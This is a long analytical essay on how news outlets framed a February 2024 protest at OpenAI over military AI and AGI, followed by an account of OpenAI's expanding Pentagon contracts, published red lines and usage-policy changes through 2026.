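Most people who heard about the protest probably never saw the organisers' announcement. They relied on journalists, who chose which demand to put first, what to explain and what to leave out. Because of these choices, known as framing, two reports with the same facts can leave different impressions, for example if one opens with the Pentagon and the other with AGI.

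VentureBeat interviewed both organisers, and three other reports drew on its article. The Decoder published one, and Jobs & Hire published another, *OpenAI Deleted Ban on Military Use of GPT*, the day after the protest. The third was *Protesters Rally Against OpenAI’s Military Ties and AGI Development*, which the cryptocurrency data site CryptoRank reposted from the news site Cryptopolitan.

| | VentureBeat | The Decoder | Jobs & Hire | CryptoRank |
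|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subjects in the headline, in order | Military AI, AGI | AGI | Military use, AI, military involvement | Military ties, AGI |
| First thing the protesters oppose | OpenAI's development of AI | More advanced AI | OpenAI's development of AI | OpenAI's policy changes and military clients |
| First demand in the text | Engineers should quit their work on advanced AI | OpenAI should end its relationship with the military | Engineers should stop working on advanced AI | Engineers should reconsider their work on advanced AI |
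| Turnout | Dozens | Dozens | Dozens | Dozens |
| Quoted directly on the protest | Elmore, Kirchner, the announcement | Nobody | The announcement | Nobody |
| Mentions cybersecurity | No | Yes | No | No |
| OpenAI's response to the protest | None | None | None | None |

All four reports include both demands, but the order varies, even within a single article. PauseAI's list of press coverage gives VentureBeat's headline as "Protesters gather outside OpenAI office opposing military AI and AGI", but the article began with opposition to OpenAI's development of AI and first mentioned the military two paragraphs later. The Decoder's headline mentioned only AGI, but the article listed an end to the company's military relationship as the first demand, then described AGI as the protesters' main concern.

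Some other reports on PauseAI's list had less balanced headlines. One, "Stop working with Pentagon: OpenAI staff face protests", did not mention AGI. PauseAI's page for the event links it to the technology site ReadWrite. The NewsBytes headline described protesters as "calling for AI boycott", although the announcement did not ask for one. The organisers wanted OpenAI to change what it did and its engineers to quit, whereas a boycott is normally something customers do.

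Some headlines also made the protest sound bigger than it was. VentureBeat wrote that protesters "gather", but NewsBytes wrote that they "surround" the office, which a few dozen people could hardly have done. Futurism wrote that they "swarm" the headquarters, and Jobs & Hire described OpenAI as "swamped".

### One report and three rewrites

The four reports of "dozens" of protesters almost certainly share one estimate rather than giving four independent ones. The Decoder, Jobs & Hire and CryptoRank all mention VentureBeat, and none of them reports anything from the scene that VentureBeat had not already published.

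Spelling mistakes also show how the text passed from one outlet to another. VentureBeat misspelled Kirchner's name as "Kirchener". CryptoRank has the same misspelling, and Jobs & Hire turned it into "Kitchener".

The rewriters added mistakes of their own:

- Jobs & Hire wrote that the organisers had announced their demands on 12 February. VentureBeat had quoted an earlier announcement of what they would demand on that date.
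- Jobs & Hire turned Elmore's remark about Altman and the board into one about "conflicting statements" by Altman, although she had cited only one statement of his.
- According to CryptoRank, an upcoming "AI Impact Tour" in New York, held in partnership with Microsoft, had "amplified" the protesters' position. The tour was a series of events run by VentureBeat, so the writer had probably mistaken an advertisement on the page for part of the article.

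VentureBeat did not include a response from OpenAI or say whether it had asked for one, so the outlets that rewrote its article had none to pass on. When KQED, San Francisco's public broadcaster, covered a different protest at OpenAI three months later, it reported that the company had not replied to its request for comment. The Decoder added background about OpenAI's Preparedness Team, which works on catastrophic risks, and some of Altman's earlier remarks about AGI, including his view that larger language models alone were unlikely to achieve it. None of this was a reply to the protesters or addressed the military work.

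None of the four reports includes a critic of the protest either. VentureBeat wrote that Elmore was "highlighting how frequently OpenAI has rescinded promises it made", as though the usage policy had clearly been a promise. Jobs & Hire repeated this as OpenAI's "pattern of retracting promises". Samin's criticism came out too late for VentureBeat's reporter to have read it that evening, but an OpenAI spokesperson might have made some of the same points.

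Only VentureBeat's photograph showed the protest itself. Jobs & Hire used a stock picture of protesters. The Decoder disclosed in a caption that its picture came from another protest, but the caption on its English page was in German, so many readers would not have understood it.

### What the reports did with the military story

The organisers had written that OpenAI "would be taking the Pentagon as a client", the main phrase in the later dispute about accuracy. VentureBeat changed this to "took on the Pentagon as a client", attributed it to unnamed reports, and did not explain what the work was. It also inserted "and military contract" in square brackets into a quotation from Elmore about the usage policy, and named "the autonomy of warfare" as a concern, though not the main one. Readers would have had little reason to guess that the known project was about repairing software.

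VentureBeat made the misleading part of the announcement slightly worse. The organisers supplied the phrase, but a journalist could have checked it against the January news reports, several of which described the cybersecurity work. Jobs & Hire and CryptoRank kept the word "client" and added no explanation.

Only The Decoder mentioned what the Pentagon work involved, perhaps because it had already covered the policy change. It wrote, "The company is reportedly working with the Pentagon on cybersecurity projects." The sentence is only eleven words long, so lack of space does little to explain why the other outlets left this out. No outlet, including The Decoder, mentioned that OpenAI still banned weapons use. The Decoder also placed the deleted rule in OpenAI's "terms of service" instead of its usage policy, a much smaller mistake than the organisers made when they confused the policy with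 the charter.

Other writers also gave the military story more importance as they retold it. VentureBeat described the protest as "in part" a response to the new policy, and The Decoder kept that qualification. Jobs & Hire dropped it. CryptoRank called the policy change "the catalyst for the protest", which is wrong, since Elmore had been planning to protest at OpenAI before the news broke. This shift need not reflect the writers' opinions of the Pentagon, because a protest against a recent decision is easier to explain than one that the organisers had already planned and then linked to the decision.

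### What readers learned about a pause

The demand for a pause got into the coverage mainly because Elmore talked to a reporter. VentureBeat quoted two sentences from the announcement, both from the paragraph about the Pentagon. Its article first mentioned a pause in the eighth paragraph, where Elmore asked for one "until it's safe". CryptoRank kept the word "pause" but left out "indefinite", while Jobs & Hire wrote of an indefinite "halt". The Decoder wrote that the groups wanted OpenAI "to slow or even stop" the development of AGI, which is vaguer than what either group had asked for.

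The reports covered the demand for a pause better than the reason for it. PauseAI opened its announcement by warning that AI smarter than humans could end humanity, but none of the four reports mentions this. VentureBeat wrote that the protesters mainly feared a change in "power dynamics and decision-making in society", and then quoted Kirchner on people losing the meaning they get from work. In the quotations used, Elmore said what she wanted and why companies could not govern themselves, but not why she thought AGI was dangerous. She may well have explained this to the reporter, who then left it out.

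As a result, the only organiser whose reasons for fearing AGI appeared in the article was Kirchner, who did not want a pause. A reader could easily have concluded that PauseAI wanted a worldwide halt mainly to protect people's jobs and sense of purpose. Many people would find that a weak reason for such a drastic measure, and it was not the campaign's main one. The Decoder made the confusion a little worse by attributing the worry about "the meaning of human life" to both groups.

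The coverage also left unclear what a pause would stop. VentureBeat wrote that the protesters wanted engineers to stop working on "advanced AI systems like the chatbot ChatGPT". Readers could take this as a call to shut down ChatGPT itself, which Elmore was not proposing. The coverage also omitted her idea of an international treaty, although VentureBeat and The Decoder did report the call for outside regulation.

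The Decoder gave the pause the most context, though it stated the demand less exactly than VentureBeat. It mentioned the 2023 open letter and American and European efforts to regulate AI, and directed readers to PauseAI's protester guides for more detailed arguments. It also described the "pro-AI camp" as gaining the upper hand.

### Whether the news peg worked

VentureBeat's article fits the organisers' hopes for the Pentagon story quite well. The headline led with military AI, and the text explained the recent policy change and, further down, included Elmore's demand for a global pause. If an editor chose the headline because military AI was the more interesting subject, the smaller demand about military work helped the demand for a pause reach readers.

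But the headlines mentioned a pause only where The Decoder gave the group's name. People who read only the headline would have learned that the protesters opposed AGI, military AI or both. The Decoder evidently considered opposition to AGI enough for a headline without the Pentagon, though it was following up an existing article. VentureBeat might also have come to the protest without the military story, since it was already unusual in early 2024 for two groups to protest outside the office of OpenAI, the best-known AI company, and ask its engineers to quit.

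The protests of 13 May 2024 offer a rough comparison. About a dozen people gathered outside OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters that morning, probably fewer than in February. KQED still covered the protest. Its opening sentence said the protesters wanted "a measured pause" in developing the next generation of AI. KQED also quoted their signs, one of which read "When in doubt, pause," but did not mention the military.

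Gordon (2024) put the demand for a pause in the headline of her TIME article, *Why Protesters Around the World Are Demanding a Pause on AI Development*, which covered protests in thirteen countries. The article opened with a demand that governments regulate AI companies and freeze the development of new cutting-edge models. This was much closer to what Elmore had been asking for than anything in the February reports, because only governments could impose a global pause.

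The May protests were also tied to a news event, a summit on AI due to start in Seoul the following week. This supports the idea that a recent or upcoming event helps, but suggests that the choice of event matters. A summit on AI is a natural place to ask governments for a pause, so a journalist who explains why people are protesting now will also explain the pause. The Pentagon story came with its own demand, which competed with the pause for space in the headline and the first few paragraphs.

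The comparison is imperfect because a protest in thirteen countries is bigger news than one in San Francisco, whatever the protesters demand, and OpenAI was presenting a new model on the same day. A summit also does not guarantee coverage, as Elmore's protest in October 2023 had shown. It may only make the coverage more likely to be about the pause.

By October 2026, a demand to halt AI development could make a headline in San Francisco without being tied to a military story or a summit. KQED's *Freeze AI Now* (2026) covered a rally at OpenAI's headquarters, part of a nationwide protest, and summarised the protesters' aims as a freeze on rapid AI development and more regulation by Congress. This is limited evidence about press coverage in 2024, when far fewer people were paying attention to the issue.

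News about military use of AI can still draw coverage to other complaints. *The Rage at OpenAI Has Grown So Immense*, Landymore's March 2026 article in Futurism, described a protest by about fifty people after OpenAI made a new agreement with the Pentagon. He quoted one protester on the water and electricity that AI uses and another on the damage to art and journalism. He wrote that some people were "latching onto" the anger at OpenAI to make broader criticisms. Elmore had tried to do something similar in 2024.

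Landymore also mentioned the February 2024 protest, but described it only as one over OpenAI's "cooperation with the military", without mentioning AGI or a pause. A military agreement prompted his article, so he had good reason to focus on that side of the earlier protest, but his readers would not have learned that the organisers wanted anything else.

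## Whether limited work with the Pentagon led to more

In the comments on Samin's post, Elmore called even harmless military work "a foot in the door". Max, the listener who suggested the Pentagon demand, had already made the argument more fully on The Inside View. He knew that OpenAI was offering cybersecurity tools and that it still ruled out weapons. But he was worried that the company had unexpectedly expanded its military work, and he thought it would feel free to go a little further next time if nobody pushed back.

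This argument combines a prediction that OpenAI's military work would expand towards the uses the protesters feared with a causal claim that the early, harmless work made this expansion more likely. The prediction could be right even if the causal claim is wrong, because OpenAI might have won the same contracts without helping DARPA. In that case, stopping the cybersecurity work in 2024 would have achieved very little.

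### OpenAI's military work from 2024 to 2026

For most of 2024, the work seems to have stayed small, with a research agreement planned and, by OpenAI's account, no tools sold to the Defense Department. But Hays (2024) reported in *The new ‘land grab’ for AI companies, from Meta to OpenAI* that leading AI developers had started, deepened or sought relationships with the military in the preceding months. Some had changed their own rules or made exceptions to them.

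In December 2024, ten months after the protest, OpenAI announced a partnership with Anduril, a company that makes military drones and other weapons. The companies planned to use OpenAI's models to improve systems that detect hostile drones and help troops respond to them. OpenAI presented the work as defensive and consistent with its policies. But it was very different from repairing open-source software, because helping a soldier decide whether to shoot down a drone is arguably part of using a weapon, even if nobody is on board.

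In June 2025, OpenAI announced its first large military contract, a pilot programme worth up to $200 million. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office announced awards with the same ceiling to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI on 14 July (CDAO, 2025). OpenAI said every use had to follow its usage policies, which still prohibited weapons use.

The contracts became public only after a lawsuit. According to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026), the four companies agreed to build prototypes that would "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making". Possible uses ranged from logistics to intelligence and "warfighting". The companies would also advise the Pentagon on its AI strategy, join simulated exercises and forecast the risks of their own future models. In return, they could receive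 briefings on military missions and threats. Later versions added more work, but the government redacted the descriptions.

In February 2026 OpenAI agreed to put ChatGPT on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform for its staff. OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) describes a custom version for unclassified work such as summarising policy documents and drafting contracts. OpenAI accepted the Pentagon's condition of "all lawful uses", but Semafor reported that the company kept the model's ordinary safeguards, so ChatGPT could still refuse some requests.

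ChatGPT went live on the platform on 31 August, after months of security testing. Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026) reported that officials from OpenAI and the Pentagon said they did not want to use the platform's models for combat. If so, the platform, which is for more than three million people, mostly handles the army paperwork that even some critics of the 2024 policy change would have accepted.

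The terms of OpenAI's separate prototype contract are less clear. On 6 February, OpenAI and the government signed a document accepting an expanded version of the contract. The government later released a copy of that version, under which OpenAI was to supply models with "minimal refusal rates" for national security work. A government lawyer first confirmed that this was the final contract, then withdrew the confirmation, according to The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026). OpenAI said it had rejected the clause and that the released document was a draft. Neither side gave The Intercept the final text, so outsiders can't check OpenAI's account, but the copy does show that the Pentagon wanted the clause.

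### The agreement on classified systems

On 27 February 2026 OpenAI agreed to let the Pentagon use its models on classified networks for "all lawful purposes". The next day it published part of the contract in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), using the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department. It also listed three "red lines", or uses it would not support. On 2 March, after criticism, it added wording on surveillance. The published contract terms are weaker than the red lines.

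| Subject | OpenAI's red line | Published contract terms |
|---|---|---|
| Surveillance | No mass domestic surveillance | No intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, "consistent with applicable laws" |
| Autonomous weapons | No use to direct them | No use to direct them independently where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control |
| High-stakes decisions | No automated decisions | No use to take over decisions that require human approval under the same rules |

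The red line on weapons is absolute, whereas the contract's limit depends on the government's rules. The contract cites a Pentagon directive on autonomous weapons, but describes it as requiring tests before the military uses such systems, not as banning them. OpenAI replied that the contract refers to the laws and policies in force when it was signed, so later changes would not loosen the limits. But in the published text, only the weapons directive has a date that makes clear which version applies.

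OpenAI relied more on technical safeguards. It would run the models in the cloud on its own terms and keep control of the software that blocks prohibited uses. Employees with security clearance would also monitor the work. OpenAI argued that the models could not power fully autonomous weapons because these would need AI running on the weapon itself. Keeping the models in the cloud would hinder their use in a drone that has to choose targets after losing its connection, but it would not stop an officer at a base from using them to find buildings to bomb.

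The February amendment to the agreement also allows OpenAI's engineers to work in "warfighting support settings", including combatant commands, the headquarters that direct American military operations in a region or field. The Intercept found a section on "System Oversight" in OpenAI's contract that did not appear in the documents it had received about Google and xAI. The government had redacted all of it, so it is hard to know how much control the section gives OpenAI.

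The March amendment made a clearer difference to surveillance. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the earlier wording covered only "private information", so the Pentagon might have been free to analyse location records and browsing histories bought from data brokers. The new wording covers these too. OpenAI also said that the Pentagon's intelligence agencies would not use its services. These include the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, where an official had hoped in 2023 that tools like ChatGPT would help analysts.

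This exclusion may not last, because Altman said the contract could be changed to include the agencies. Katrina Mulligan, who leads OpenAI's national security partnerships, wrote that she would want to work with the National Security Agency "if the right safeguards were in place". The Intercept (2026) reported that she also declined to publish more of the contract, so it was unclear whether the exclusion was legally binding.

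Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, called the new wording a significant improvement with respect to surveillance but pointed out that it did not address autonomous weapons (Nolan, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI is renegotiating with the Pentagon*).

### The limits at the end of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI published its principles for national security partnerships, which address targeting much more directly than its earlier policies. Uses related to targeting are "not categorically disallowed", though systems that perform critical parts of the process need closer review. OpenAI also does not rule out offensive operations. It requires "appropriate human judgment" over the use of force, but people can exercise this by deciding in advance what kind of target a system may engage, where and for how long, without having to approve each action.

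OpenAI's red line on autonomous weapons is hard to interpret. A system that picks individual targets within limits set by a commander would normally count as autonomous, yet OpenAI's principles do not rule one out. In September a spokesperson repeated that the signed agreement prohibits using OpenAI's technology to direct autonomous weapons. That statement is compatible with the principles if the contract is stricter than they are, but the published part of the contract does not show whether it is.

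The usage policy that took effect on 20 November 2026 still bans weapons uses, including conventional weapons, and still requires OpenAI's approval for national security uses. But OpenAI also says it may exempt particular partners from "certain restrictions", without specifying whether the weapons ban is one of them. Existing agreements continue to apply, according to OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026). The public therefore cannot tell from the ban what the Pentagon is allowed to do.

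Max and Elmore's prediction was largely right. In January 2024 it was unclear whether OpenAI's rules allowed intelligence analysis for targeting. By July 2026 the company had said it might approve such work. Elmore had asked how anyone could know that OpenAI's next change wouldn't allow weapons, and OpenAI has since given itself a way to make exceptions.

There is less evidence that the worst version of the prediction came true. The documents do not show OpenAI designing a weapon or its models choosing targets in an attack, although the redactions could hide a great deal. According to The Intercept, the Wall Street Journal reported in March 2026 that the US military had used an AI model for "target identification" while bombing Iran, but that model was Anthropic's.

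### Why the work expanded

OpenAI's 2025 contract probably made its 2026 agreement on classified networks more likely. The agreement amended that contract, and the prototypes became the basis for tools the Pentagon now uses on those networks. The two sides already knew each other and could add work without starting again.

The link between the cybersecurity work and the 2025 contract is weaker. When OpenAI announced ChatGPT for GenAI.mil, it wrote that it was "building on our existing work with the Pentagon" and gave the DARPA project as its first example. This fits the foot-in-the-door argument, but companies often mention earlier projects when they announce new ones, whether or not the earlier projects helped them get the new work.

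xAI is a useful comparison. It was not among the AI companies that DARPA named as partners in 2023, yet two years later it received a contract with the same ceiling as OpenAI's. A company evidently did not need to start with open-source cybersecurity to get one. The comparison isn't perfect, since xAI's founder, Elon Musk, already had a major defence supplier in SpaceX.

A company that has done some military work can still refuse later agreements, as Anthropic did. It had joined the DARPA project and accepted a $200 million prototype contract, but it refused to sign the 2026 agreement without contractual bans on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. The government responded by declaring it a "supply chain risk" and trying to ban federal agencies from using its services. A federal judge overturned the designation in August.

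The government's response suggests another way early work could lead to more. Max and Elmore had worried that OpenAI would find it easier to agree to further requests, but refusing may also have become harder, because a company that already supplies the military risks losing customers if it turns down the next request.

Demand from the Pentagon explains much of the expansion, even if OpenAI's earlier limited work had no effect. By 1 May 2026 the Pentagon had agreements with eight companies, including chipmakers, cloud providers and AI developers, to use their technology on classified networks, according to the Department of War's *The War Department Announces Agreements with Leading AI Companies*. The department wanted several suppliers to avoid depending on one, so it had a reason to approach OpenAI regardless of what the company had done in 2024. The armed forces had also been able to get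 OpenAI's models through Microsoft since 2023.

Competition mattered too. Semafor reported that Google and xAI accepted the "all lawful uses" condition before OpenAI did, and that some OpenAI employees thought their company should join GenAI.mil to keep xAI's chatbot, Grok, from gaining an advantage. In 2025, Google had also dropped its own promise not to use AI for weapons or certain kinds of surveillance. Because several companies loosened their rules within a couple of years, a shared cause is a more likely explanation than OpenAI's work on open-source software.

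The collapse of Anthropic's talks with the Pentagon explains when OpenAI made its February agreement better than why it made one. As those talks went badly, the Pentagon and OpenAI began working on an alternative, and they reached a deal hours after the administration turned against Anthropic. Altman later admitted that the deal was rushed. But OpenAI had already accepted "all lawful uses" for GenAI.mil and agreed to expand its prototype contract earlier that month.

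Deleting the ban on military use probably mattered more than the DARPA project, because it allowed a contract that had to comply with OpenAI's usage policies. But if the ban had still been in place in 2025, OpenAI could have removed it as easily as it did in 2024, with a much larger contract as the reason.

### OpenAI's case for the work

OpenAI argues that democracies need powerful AI to defend themselves against countries that are adopting it without the same regard for rights. The examples in *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* include cyber defence and biological security, where OpenAI thinks AI could give defenders an advantage. OpenAI also states in its principles that governments need access to AI to understand and regulate it.

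A second argument, made by OpenAI, is that a small group of private companies should not determine how elected governments defend their countries. Khlaaf, by then at the AI Now Institute, shares part of this concern. She told The Intercept that she worried about companies having power over decisions in war that are ultimately a state's responsibility. But she also worried about models with few safeguards, so she would not simply leave the choice to the Pentagon.

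OpenAI accepts that its technology could give governments too much power, an outcome its charter commits it to avoid. Its answer is to refuse some uses and help courts, auditors and legislators oversee the rest. In a statement that Amnesty International published, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its policies had "long prohibited" automating high-stakes national security decisions without human review. This somewhat overstates its earlier policy, because its January 2024 examples of such decisions did not include defence.

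A practical argument for taking part is that if OpenAI refused, the Pentagon could buy from a competitor with weaker safeguards. OpenAI claims that its February agreement had more guardrails than any earlier agreement for classified use. This is a serious argument about any single contract, but it can justify almost any next step as long as some other company is willing to go further, which is close to what Max originally worried about.

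### The protests of March 2026

The 2026 agreement provoked much more opposition than the 2024 policy change. On 3 March QuitGPT, a campaign that urges people to stop using ChatGPT, picketed OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters over the contract. Crowds at the office that month were small, perhaps no bigger than in February 2024. Protesters also displayed models of "killer robots" in front of the Capitol in Washington on 6 March.

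On 21 March nearly 200 people marched in San Francisco for a pause in AI development that would take effect only if certain conditions were met. Their demand was more limited than Elmore's indefinite pause. In 2024 the organisers had used the Pentagon story to get attention for a pause, but this time the call for a pause drew far more people than the picket. The difference in turnout may be due more to planning than to the two issues, because the march took place more than three weeks after the agreement, whereas opponents of the contract had only days to organise.

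Holding separate events also avoided a problem from 2024, because someone like Habryka, who supported a pause but not the demand about the Pentagon, could join the march without appearing to oppose military contracts. People who only wanted OpenAI to change its contract could join the picket.

The picket cannot have caused the March amendment, because OpenAI published the new wording on 2 March, the day before the picket. Axios reported that the two sides had not yet formally signed it, so later protests could at most have discouraged them from backing out. The amendment also gave the picketers little of what they might have wanted, since the Pentagon kept access to OpenAI's models on classified networks.

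Criticism in general very probably caused the changes to OpenAI's Pentagon contract. Altman approached the Pentagon to rework it only days after signing, following what Axios called "widespread backlash". The changes also matched a specific complaint, that the first version left commercially available data unprotected. Altman wrote to employees that the deal had "looked opportunistic and sloppy".

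It is hard to tell which critics mattered most. Many OpenAI employees had signed an open letter supporting Anthropic, and Aidan McLaughlin, a research scientist at OpenAI, posted that he did not think "this deal was worth it". Some staff wanted independent lawyers to review the full contract. Altman addressed his message to employees before sharing it publicly, which suggests that their opinion was one of his main concerns.

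Customers were protesting too. Anthropic's chatbot Claude reached the top of Apple's App Store for the first time, which Nolan took as a sign that people were switching. The ranking shows that many people were installing Claude, but it doesn't measure how many had stopped paying for ChatGPT. Altman was also answering thousands of questions on X, many of them about surveillance. All of this happened over one weekend, so it would be a mistake to credit the amendment to any one group.

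### What the 2024 protest changed

OpenAI did not meet the February 2024 protesters' demand about the Pentagon. It kept working with the military, announced the Anduril partnership within a year and accepted a much larger contract six months after that. None of the main press reports on the protest included a reply from the company. OpenAI does not mention the protest in its 2026 announcements about GenAI.mil and the classified agreement.

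The protest might have slowed OpenAI down, but there is no good evidence that it did. Max argued that each step becomes easier if nobody objects. The protesters did object, and the work expanded anyway, but a few dozen people on one evening were too little opposition to test his idea properly. The 2026 amendment suggests that OpenAI does respond when objections hurt the company enough.

Elmore's decision to focus on employees looks better in hindsight. According to Semafor, OpenAI spent months considering whether its staff would accept the deployment of ChatGPT for GenAI.mil before announcing it. The company evidently thought that employees could cause trouble. But this was about two years after the protest, when employees had much larger military contracts to think about, and Semafor did not link the company's concern to the protesters.
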